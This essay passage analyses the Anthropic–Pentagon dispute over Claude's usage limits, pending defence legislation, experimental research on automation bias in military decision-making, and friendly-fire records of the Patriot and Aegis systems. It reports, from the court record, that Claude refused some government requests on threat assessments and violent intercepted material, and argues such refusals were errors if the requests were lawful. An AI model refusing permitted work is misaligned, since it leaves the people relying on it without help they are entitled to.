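Under all these rules, officials and officers decide which errors to accept. Anthropic claimed some of that authority for the supplier. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account of the contract, given in a court petition. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government, then insisted in September that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans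 and lethal autonomous warfare. On 4 March 2026 Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes.

Anthropic argued that current frontier models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance is mainly about privacy, and a more accurate model would not remove it. So only the limit on weapons depends on an error rate.

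A developer has a reasonable claim to be heard on that point. It has usually tested its model more than any customer has and knows of failures the customer has not seen. Aircraft makers set operating limits for similar reasons. But an air force can choose to exceed those limits in wartime, while a model with built-in restrictions may refuse. PJ Media reports that, according to the court record, Claude refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material that described violence. If those requests were lawful, the refusals were also errors, and they left any analyst who needed a threat assessment without one.

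The Pentagon argued that commanders could not be certain Claude would perform a lawful task when they needed it. It did not accuse Anthropic of secretly sabotaging the model. A democratic argument also supports the Pentagon, since voters can remove a government that uses force badly but have no say over a company's usage policy. The Pentagon also reviews autonomous weapons itself, so Anthropic's limit would matter only for a weapon that Pentagon reviewers had approved or exempted. A supporter of Anthropic could answer that the Deputy Secretary can waive the review, that the White House has ordered a rewrite of the directive, and that Hegseth told officials in his strategy to accept imperfect alignment. Neither side seems to have published an error rate for Claude at selecting targets or said how low it would need to be.

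The courts have so far reached different results under different statutes. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 and found that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. That statute focuses on adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a system. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, the designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713, which covers "any person" who could deny, disrupt or manipulate the operation of a technology. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the case depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions and rejected its claim of retaliation. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought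 the majority had read "manipulate" too broadly.

The appeals court did not have to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets, and it did not order Anthropic to sell Claude for that purpose. A supplier can still refuse the Pentagon's terms, but the Pentagon may then remove the product from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work, as it is doing with Claude. The ruling still allows other federal agencies to buy Claude. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A smaller company with similar doubts about its model would probably accept the Pentagon's terms.

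On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, and that the Pentagon had not given it proper process before the designation. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not seem to have decided on the request by early December.

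A supplier knows a great deal about where its model fails but much less about what a commander stands to lose by not using it. It could therefore give the government its measured error rates and leave the final decision on whether to accept them to officials. The government would then need to check the supplier's figures independently, and the proposed cut to its chief tester's office would make this harder.

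### The defence bill for 2027

Congress may write some of these decisions into law through the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would make the Pentagon's review process statutory and require systems to let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. According to Liang, systems would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures and near misses. The draft would ban the use of AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

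Two other prohibitions in the draft resemble Anthropic's limits. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would ban lethal force without appropriate levels of human judgment, and ban the use of the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The first prohibition is weaker than a ban on autonomous weapons because it relies on Directive 3000.09's undefined phrase about human judgment. The committee endorses autonomous weapons and wants the department to "maximize uses" of them.

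The Senate draft could also narrow the gap for decision support. A stand-alone bill in the U.S. Congress with the same wording about ultimate responsibility covers autonomous weapons and any "artificial intelligence capability" that the department develops, acquires or operates. The Senate draft sets no numerical limit on error, but it would have the chief tester's office ensure that systems are "sufficiently robust to minimize failures". The House draft would instead direct the Pentagon to update its own policies on autonomous weapons and AI, as Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026) reported in May.

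None of this is law yet. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, but the Senate failed to open debate on its own version that month and had not returned to it by mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that committee staff were negotiating a compromise and that lawmakers were still trying to add restrictions on chip exports on 1 December. Both bills expire if Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027. Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind most of the Senate's AI language, is in line to chair the committee that would then start again.

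## Do soldiers and officials trust machine advice too much?

An official who accepts a 5% false positive rate usually assumes that someone will catch many of those errors later. But that person may trust the software too much, or may have learned to ignore it. To measure automation bias directly, researchers need to give people a task with a known right answer, give them some wrong advice, and count how often they follow it. Much of the research on military AI uses easier methods, such as asking officers whether they trust a system or would approve a strike.

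### The cockpit experiments

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka did much of the early work in the 1990s, using flight simulators. In an experiment they published with Mark Burdick in 1999, students watched a set of gauges, some with help from a computer that announced problems and recommended responses. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. When it failed to announce an event, the students using it noticed the event about 59% of the time, compared with about 97% for students who had only the gauges. When it gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and the researchers had told them the gauges were always right. In an earlier simulator study, airline pilots who received a false warning of an engine fire shut the engine down even though their other instruments looked normal.

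People also seem to check software less when its performance is constant. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had volunteers monitor an automated engine system while doing two other flying tasks. Volunteers whose automation had constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, compared with about four-fifths for those whose automation alternated between more and less reliable periods. In a 2016 review of the research, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera also found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

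In the 2026 paper cited earlier on Lavender, Kahn and colleagues infer from that review that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. This is plausible, but the comparison changes both the average accuracy and how constant it is. In the 1993 experiment, constancy seemed to matter more, since people also did badly with automation whose accuracy stayed at a little over half.

A more accurate model can reduce the number of errors that get through even if analysts check its advice less carefully. Suppose, using invented figures, that the launcher model makes 100 wrong recommendations in every 1,000 and analysts catch 80 of them, so 20 get through. An improved model makes only 20 wrong recommendations, but the analysts have become complacent and catch just six (30% instead of 80%), so 14 get through. The danger is that an approving official will assume the analysts still catch 80% and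 expect four errors instead of 14.

### Nine thousand people and an aircraft test

Most of this early research used small American samples and had little to do with military decisions. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave a military task to about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The samples were nationally representative except in China and Russia, where they covered only urban adults. The study appeared in a journal in 2024.

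Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They began with five practice rounds, with no time limit and immediate feedback. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had seven or ten seconds and some of the aircraft's features were hidden. In the first five test rounds, they could still see enough to work out the answer. The last five were harder, and in some of them one of the three features was completely hidden.

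After the participant answered, a "team member" offered advice, and the participant could keep the first answer or change it. The researchers varied three things at random:

- The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm.
- It had either "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still going through them.
- Its advice was either right or wrong.

These make eight combinations. In a ninth condition, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

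Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they got advice. They switched most often for a human analyst described as extensively tested, but when the adviser was described as still in testing, they switched more often for the algorithm. Calling the algorithm extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points, while harder rounds raised switching on the algorithm's advice by about 3.5 points. People who had done well during practice changed their answers less often.

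The best-known result is that people with some knowledge of AI were the most likely to switch when the algorithm advised them. Horowitz and Kahn combined a short quiz, questions about familiarity with the subject, and experience of programming and AI products into one index. People at the bottom of the index had a 20% chance of switching. The chance rose to 25% further up the index, then fell to 16% at the top. For familiarity alone the rise was steeper, from 19% to 29%, followed by a fall to 22%. Horowitz and Kahn explain this by the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this account, complete novices are wary of algorithms, beginners trust them too much, and experts know when to check.

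The curve does appear in the data, but the phrase "a little knowledge" could mislead. Switching peaked near the average score on the index, so the people who relied most on the algorithm were fairly typical members of the public. The sample also included few experts to compare them with. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from zero to one.

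A bigger problem is that switching measures reliance, not over-reliance. The algorithm was right about half the time by design, so someone who dropped a wrong answer for the algorithm's right one counts the same in the curve as someone whom the algorithm misled. Participants had averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would give 2.5. People who do barely better than chance would be sensible to defer to an extensively tested adviser. The study shows which people were most willing to take an algorithm's advice, but saying they were too willing is an interpretation.

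### Cadets and the public

Horowitz and Kahn defended surveying the public partly by arguing that there was no reason to expect military operators to do this task differently. They and Laura Resnick Samotin, of the US Military Academy at West Point, then tested that assumption. Officers work under pressure to decide quickly and may know little about how AI fails, which could make them defer to it. But cadets learn about military technology and its limits, and they can expect their lives to depend on it, which could make them less deferential.

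In May 2025 the researchers gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The paper contains two sets of switching rates. The rate is 0.23 for the public and 0.14 for the cadets in its summary tables, but 0.116 and 0.065 in the text. The tables count only rounds in which a participant received advice (6,254 for the public and 2,072 for the cadets), so the cadets changed their answer in about 14% of the rounds in which they could.

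Kahn and colleagues do not explain why the rates in the text are about half those in the table, but the cause is probably the denominator. The public's rates in the text, 0.121 for AI advice and 0.111 for human advice, add up to 0.232, the overall rate in the table. That would happen if the researchers divided the switches under each kind of advice by all the advised rounds, instead of by the half that had that kind of advice. If so, doubling the rates in the text gives roughly the true rates.

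| Advice | Public, as given in the text | Public, doubled | Cadets, as given in the text | Cadets, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an AI algorithm | 0.121 | 24% | 0.065 | 13% |
| From a human analyst | 0.111 | 22% | 0.061 | 12% |
| Described as extensively tested | 0.117 | 23% | 0.085 | 17% |
| Described as still in testing | 0.114 | 23% | 0.046 | 9% |

The cadets' figures fit this explanation less exactly, since they add up to about 0.13 and the table has 0.14. The groups can still be compared either way, because both sets of figures are too low by about the same factor.

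The cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, but hardly at all to whether it was a person or a machine. The young members of the public paid attention to neither. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' behaviour as well calibrated, and it was, given what the cadets had been told. But the researchers had set the accuracy at random, so the adviser described as "extensively tested" was wrong just as often as the other one. A supplier could have won the cadets' trust by exaggerating its testing.

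### Following wrong advice

Switching rates alone do not show who was misled, so Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against the guide. The public changed a right answer to match wrong advice in 143 of 1,592 such rounds (9.0%), and the cadets did so in 20 of 516 (3.9%).

These percentages understate automation bias, because the totals seem to include rounds in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. The researchers' regression uses only the rounds with wrong advice. It estimates the chance of following that advice at 18.2% for the public (95% confidence interval 15.0% to 21.3%) and 8.3% for the cadets (4.4% to 12.1%). The cadets' estimate depends on very few errors, but the intervals do not overlap.

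The difference between the groups may be even larger. With only two possible answers, wrong advice can mislead only a person whose first answer was right. The cadets were right in 77% of the practice rounds and the public in 52%. If each group was as accurate in the easier test rounds as in practice, wrong advice led the public to abandon about 35% of their right answers (18.2/52) and the cadets about 11% (8.3/77). Both groups were probably less accurate under time pressure, which would make both figures higher.

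The paper's figures for rejecting correct advice are much less useful. Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in 45.1% of the public's rounds and 44.4% of the cadets', and conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice. But 45.1% of the public's 1,592 rounds is 718. If the AI was right in about half of the rounds, or 796, the public "rejected" its correct advice about 90% of the time, which is hard to believe of a group that changed its answers fairly readily.

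This is probably because many of them had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues write that they used only rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer. Yet without any exclusions, the design would produce about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice for the public (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9) and 524 for the cadets, almost exactly the totals they used. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer. The study therefore gives a usable estimate of how often people followed wrong advice, but not of how often they unreasonably refused right advice.

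It also leaves out errors of omission, which Mosier and Skitka's students made when the computer gave no alert. Participants who received no advice could not revise their answers, so the researchers could not tell whether the lack of advice had made them less careful.

### Did training make the difference?

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) attributes the cadets' results to their education. That may be correct, but Kahn and colleagues say their study cannot prove it. They did not train some cadets and leave others untrained, or test the same cadets before and after a course.

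The groups differed in many other ways. The cadets were 72% male, compared with 43% of the public sample, and 59% had a scientific or technical education, compared with 36%. The public sample came from nine countries. The regression adjusts for age, sex, practice accuracy, knowledge of AI and trust in it, but not for nationality or the qualities West Point selects for.

No adjustment can remove the three-year gap between the surveys either, because all the members of the public answered in 2022 and all the cadets in 2025. ChatGPT was released in November 2022. By 2025 many people had used chatbots and seen them produce made-up facts, which might have made anyone more wary of a machine's advice. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably not changed much. But they also write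 that some of the cadets' higher scores on AI knowledge and experience are "undoubtedly" due to greater exposure since 2022. An inexpensive new survey of the public, using the same task, would settle much of this.

The cadets were also volunteers. The director of a compulsory course emailed 529 of them and offered a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points, and 44.6% finished the survey. Those who did may have been more careful than their classmates, and careful people probably check advice more. Cadets are also not yet officers, and Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

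There is decent evidence that this group of future officers followed wrong advice about half as often as young members of the public did three years earlier. An army could check whether its own course works by randomly assigning soldiers to take it now or later, then testing both groups after the first has finished and before the second starts.

### A replica of a targeting system

The Israeli experiments came closer to a real decision to use force. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online by the Journal of Conflict Resolution on 2 July, recreated the interface and functions of a decision-support system used in military targeting. According to the abstract, which Schneier reproduces, two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" rather than the automation bias many people had feared.

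The law scholar Yahli Shereshevsky ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property.

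The outcome measured was therefore approval of a strike, and the published descriptions do not mention any test of whether people followed wrong advice. Such a test matters because people can trust a machine less than they trust a colleague and still trust it too much. Suppose participants approve 80 of 100 strikes that human officers propose and 70 of 100 that software proposes, and only 60 of the targets in each set are valid. The comparison would show aversion to the algorithm, because people approved fewer of its strikes. But they would also have approved at least ten invalid targets on the software's recommendation, which is automation bias on the usual definition.

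The study does count against the narrower claim that military personnel defer more to intelligence from AI than from human analysts, at least for these participants. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a project page that appears to describe the same research at the planning stage, presents that comparison as the central question. Shereshevsky writes that the researchers found no evidence of automation bias "in this context". He complains that legal scholars often assume people will defer to AI until their judgement is little more than a rubber stamp, and that they seldom cite evidence for this, but he also asks readers to treat a single study with caution.

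### What the explanations did

The researchers also tested "explainable AI" features, which show a user some of the information behind a recommendation. A commenter on Schneier's blog who had looked at the paper says these were three points of source data, shown in the second experiment. According to the abstract, the features reduce algorithm aversion, but Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information "eliminated the gap" between the two groups. Both may be describing the same result, since researchers often call a gap eliminated when it is too small for their test to detect.

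If only the second experiment included explanations, some of the change could also come from differences between the two groups of participants.

A smaller gap does not necessarily mean better decisions, because people could close it by approving more of the software's strikes. Decisions would improve if the extra strikes were against valid targets, but get worse if an explanation had only made a bad recommendation look more convincing. The abstract reports that the features also promoted "more thoughtful evaluations", which would be more valuable than extra trust. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2025 review, warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. To test whether a particular display helps people catch errors, researchers must include some wrong recommendations.

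According to the same commenter, the paper's tables link higher approval to wanting revenge against the adversary, being male and being politically conservative. If that summary is right, whether a recommendation becomes a strike depends partly on factors unrelated to the software or to how much anyone trusts it.

Aversion also does not guarantee fewer strikes. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. If officers approved 80% of the human-found targets and 40% of the AI-generated ones (both rates are invented), they would approve 80 strikes a year from the first and 20 a day from the second. He and the lawyer Yuval Shany argue that armies held back in the past partly because they could not find enough targets, and that software removes this limit even if every target is lawful. Among other responses, they suggest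 presuming a software-assisted strike illegal when the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number. Shereshevsky acknowledges that this part of their argument is theoretical, and it is unclear whether an army determined to destroy as much as possible would be much slower without the software.

### What officers say they trust

Surveys of serving officers are rarer than surveys of the public. Paul Lushenko's 2025 *AI, Trust, and the War Room* reports one. It used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge invented systems whose features vary at random, to find which features affect trust. Lushenko and Robert Sparrow had surveyed cadets the year before. Kahn and colleagues summarise this work as finding that military respondents trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight" of it.

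That is reassuring as an attitude, but the West Point study suggests that attitudes are a poor guide to behaviour. On an index of general trust in AI, the cadets scored 0.61 and the young public 0.59, almost the same, yet the public followed wrong advice more than twice as often. Within the combined sample, neither trust in AI nor knowledge of it predicted who would follow wrong advice. (The regression looked for a straight-line relationship with knowledge, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the nine-country survey.)

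The public and the cadets did differ on individual questions. Kahn and colleagues calculated net scores by subtracting the percentage who disagreed from the percentage who agreed. On whether AI is on balance more accurate than people, the public's net score was plus 26.6 and the cadets' was minus 6.9. The cadets were also more excited about AI than the public and more inclined to call it dangerous. Defense One reports some of the net scores as if they were the percentage who agreed. The cadets' net score of 87.7 on whether AI has many beneficial uses means that more than 87.7% of them agreed.

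There is even less evidence about officials. The people in these experiments judged one aircraft or one strike at a time, and none had to decide whether a system was accurate enough to deploy.

### Why the results differ

These findings seem to conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Mosier and Skitka's students and some of the West Point participants followed wrong advice. The nine-country survey recorded any change of answer, and the Israeli study recorded approvals. The results can all be true, and the Israeli study does not prove that soldiers resist bad recommendations, because it did not measure that.

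The stakes also differed. Calling a friendly aircraft an enemy in a survey has no consequences for the participant, while the Israeli participants had to imagine killing civilians, and they were most averse to the software when many civilians would die. Approving a strike is also an action, and psychologists have found that people blame harmful actions more than equally harmful failures to act. This tendency would incline an unsure officer to refuse. But it would also apply to a human analyst's recommendation, so it cannot by itself explain why participants treated the software differently. Perhaps they thought a death would be harder to defend if they had relied on a machine, though that is speculation.

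Time and skill affect how much a person can check. Participants had seven seconds and the tail was hidden, so many could do little except guess or take the advice. An imagery analyst with an hour and years of practice has better reasons to overrule the machine and is more likely to be right when doing so.

The experiments also differ from daily use in how often the advice was wrong. The aircraft advice was wrong about half the time, and participants saw only ten rounds of it. The officers who used Lavender had reportedly found it right most of the time before their unit dropped its fuller checks. This is much closer to the steady accuracy that made people careless in the laboratory. The aircraft studies did not reproduce that accuracy, and neither did the Israeli study, as far as the published descriptions show. A soldier who rejects the AI's advice early in an experiment might accept it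 without checking after 300 correct matches.

Using hypothetical decisions could have biased the results in either direction. Participants had no superior demanding more targets and no second task to distract them, so they may have been more careful than officers at war. But they also had little reason to try hard, since West Point paid its bonus for finishing the survey, not for identifying the aircraft correctly.

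An individual's judgement matters less when an institution has already decided how far to trust the machine. Israeli commanders, for example, reportedly let officers approve Lavender's targets after checking only that each target was male. Kahn and colleagues propose laboratory experiments with whole teams to study the effect of such procedures.

A more realistic test would have serving operators work several long shifts with a system that is right 95% of the time, occasionally give them a wrong match or no alert, and compare them with operators who work unaided. Until someone publishes such a test, the closest substitute is the record of real air defence crews. They have fired on friendly aircraft that their system misidentified, and they have also rejected a correct identification of an airliner.

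## What does the air defence record show?

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis classify what their radars detect using rules that engineers wrote rather than patterns learned from examples. They are still useful evidence about how people act on a machine's labels, because governments investigated the systems' worst mistakes and published much of what they found. The official investigation of the Navy case does not support a common account in which the crew rejected its system's correct identification of an airliner.

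### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to base, killing both men aboard. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the board of inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on their screen then indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

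The system recognised such missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics. Its criteria were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. This is the labelling problem again, because someone had defined the category so widely that it included the Tornado.

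The crew checked by sending an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically with a code, and got no reply. But the system already used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for a hostile missile, so the crew's check repeated part of the system's evidence and added little to it.

Both the Tornado and the battery had problems with IFF. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure with no warning in the cockpit, although ground crew had found it working before the flight. The board concluded that a reply in Mode 4, the encrypted code, would have prevented the attack. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but it had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted system that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, but did not explain in its summary whether a Tornado without power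 to its IFF could have answered in Mode 1 either.

The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The training focused on generic threats and covered little about Iraq's own weapons or how to spot false alarms. The board called the crew fully trained, while FlightGlobal, reporting on a separate US Central Command inquiry, called them newly trained, and both may be true. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But a crew that waits for a real anti-radiation missile may die, so the decision to fire was not simply careless.

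The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. A headquarters with that picture might have recognised a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The planners of the published return route may also have taken too little account of where the Patriot batteries were.

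### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby, apparently to allow a second look before the system fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this safeguard failed. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance after the shootdowns.

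Electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer controlling the batteries from battalion level, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless a person stops it, and the first available launcher fired. The missile switched on its own seeker as it neared the supposed target, where there was a US Navy F/A-18 but no ballistic missile. According to The Register (2004), the aircraft's pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The missile killed him instantly.

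The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, says the aircraft was classified as a ballistic missile. Hawley writes that the system never classified the F/A-18, and he doubts that the launch crew knew they had hit it. If he is right, an IFF query would presumably have been useless, because the track did not belong to an aircraft. Neither source gives the time available for the decision, though Hawley notes that ballistic missile attacks often leave too little time to ask a higher headquarters.

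An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considered the recommendation unfair and a case of hindsight bias. The director either did not know or had forgotten which mode the batteries were in, which is a different failing from trusting a classification too much. Commanders had added a human decision to an automatic system without making sure that everyone understood what the decision now did.

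The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft but left little chance of stopping a ballistic missile in time. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot defended, so the new rule's effect on missile defence went untested.

### Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties

According to the Defense Science Board, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, while Patriot engaged nine real ballistic missiles and probably destroyed them all. Patriot also engaged two friendly aircraft, so 9 of its 11 engagements, or 82%, were against real missiles. Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about 0.005%. The board estimated that Patriot, with about 60 batteries deployed, could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so the error rate per observation would be even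 lower.

The board blamed part of the problem on a mismatch between the system and the war. Patriot's operating rules were largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired only nine missiles. If it had fired 900 and everything else had stayed the same, 900 of 902 engagements would have been correct, and the same errors would have looked like a much smaller problem.

These figures describe crews and software together. Measuring automation bias would also require the number of false tracks that crews saw and declined to fire on, which is not public. Research on the subject tends to start from disasters. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, uses shootdowns as its case studies, so they can't show how often operators correctly overruled their systems.

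The board also found that IFF Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had committed to fixing it permanently. An official who approved Patriot assuming that IFF would catch its mistakes was relying on a check the military already knew was weak.

### Training people to supervise Patriot

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system that the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thinks near-complete automation was reasonable for Safeguard, because few friendly aircraft would be nearby and the alternative might be a nuclear explosion. Patriot operated lower in the atmosphere, where it had to deal with many more ambiguous objects. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode.

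The Army became confident in Patriot after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the system's automatic mode, but the Army did not act on the warning and went on to reduce its crews' training and experience. A technical specialist on the investigation into the 2003 shootdowns later told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in that year's war.

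This is Hawley's own account, and someone whose warning went unheeded has a reason to see later events as proving it right. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the system.

In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever the policy requires. Supervising it is also hard to practise, because an operator may watch for hours while nothing goes wrong and then have seconds to understand an unusual situation. Before 2003 the Army certified crews largely on whether they could carry out set drills. Hawley wanted crews to face difficult cases that would teach them when to doubt the system. He also questions whether even good training can make people reliable supervisors of complex automation.

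The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training to support it. Hawley's evidence suggests that this control would achieve little if operators lacked expertise or time. He also warns against too much caution, since operators who hold the system back could be overwhelmed in a large missile attack.

After the shootdowns, the Army added oversight of decisions to fire, taught crews that the system can be wrong, and showed them how to query its classifications. But 14 years later, in 2017, Hawley reported that training had not become much longer overall and that soldiers still left these jobs before becoming proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. The Army may have improved since then.

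Patriot has also failed to stop enemy missiles. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, recounts how a Scud got past a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia in 1991 and killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error in the software grew as the computer ran, which made its missile tracking less accurate. Specialists had already written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it. Closer attention from the crew would not have helped much. Ding argues that accounts of military accidents concentrate too much on the battlefield and neglect earlier decisions by procurement officials and contractors, who often hear from operators too late to change a design.

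### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The main official record is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed its findings.

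The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran also used for military flights. The airliner headed towards the ship and did not answer radio warnings. The captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire.

The aircraft was first labelled "unidentified assumed hostile". A sailor then read a Mode II signal, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. One officer suggested it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the ship's combat information centre disputed the F-14 label.

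The Airbus was not transmitting Mode II. Crowe thought the equipment might have picked up a signal from another aircraft. The operator set the equipment's range by hand and had first set it around Bandar Abbas. Unless he moved the setting as the airliner flew on, he could receive a signal from near the airfield and attribute it to the airliner. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* reports that the data tapes recorded a continuous Mode III signal from the airliner. This is consistent with a civilian flight, although military aircraft can also use Mode III.

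The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that the crew also believed the aircraft was descending at the speed of a fighter, when it was flying slowly and climbing.

| | What the equipment showed or recorded | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Type of aircraft | No identification of type | An F-14 |
| IFF signal | Mode III from the airliner, plus at least one Mode II reading that may have come from another aircraft | Mode II from the approaching aircraft |
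| Altitude | Climbing, and above 13,000 feet when the captain fired | Descending, in the last 20 to 30 seconds before the decision |

### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

In their 2024 study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, and that the crew did not seem to recognise this. They cite a 2018 article in the naval magazine Proceedings. The official record supports the claim that Aegis showed the aircraft climbing, but not that it identified the aircraft as civilian. Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", and that the decision remained a matter for human judgement. He also wrote that the sensors gave no clear sign that the aircraft was not an F-14.

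The popular version may have grown out of the facts that the recorded data were accurate and that the crew misread some of them. In August 1988, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* was already reporting leaks that blamed the sailors instead of Aegis. But Aegis could record altitude accurately without labelling the aircraft correctly, and Crowe's review gives no sign that anyone saw the word "airliner" and rejected it.

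The Vincennes is a poor example of algorithm aversion, because the crew apparently believed the Mode II reading too readily. The altitude error is harder to explain. Fogarty's team could not reconcile the reports of a descent with the recorded data, and suggested that stress and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major part. Later analysts have proposed that the crew read the altitude of a different aircraft, because the data link had given the airliner a new track number and assigned its old one to that aircraft.

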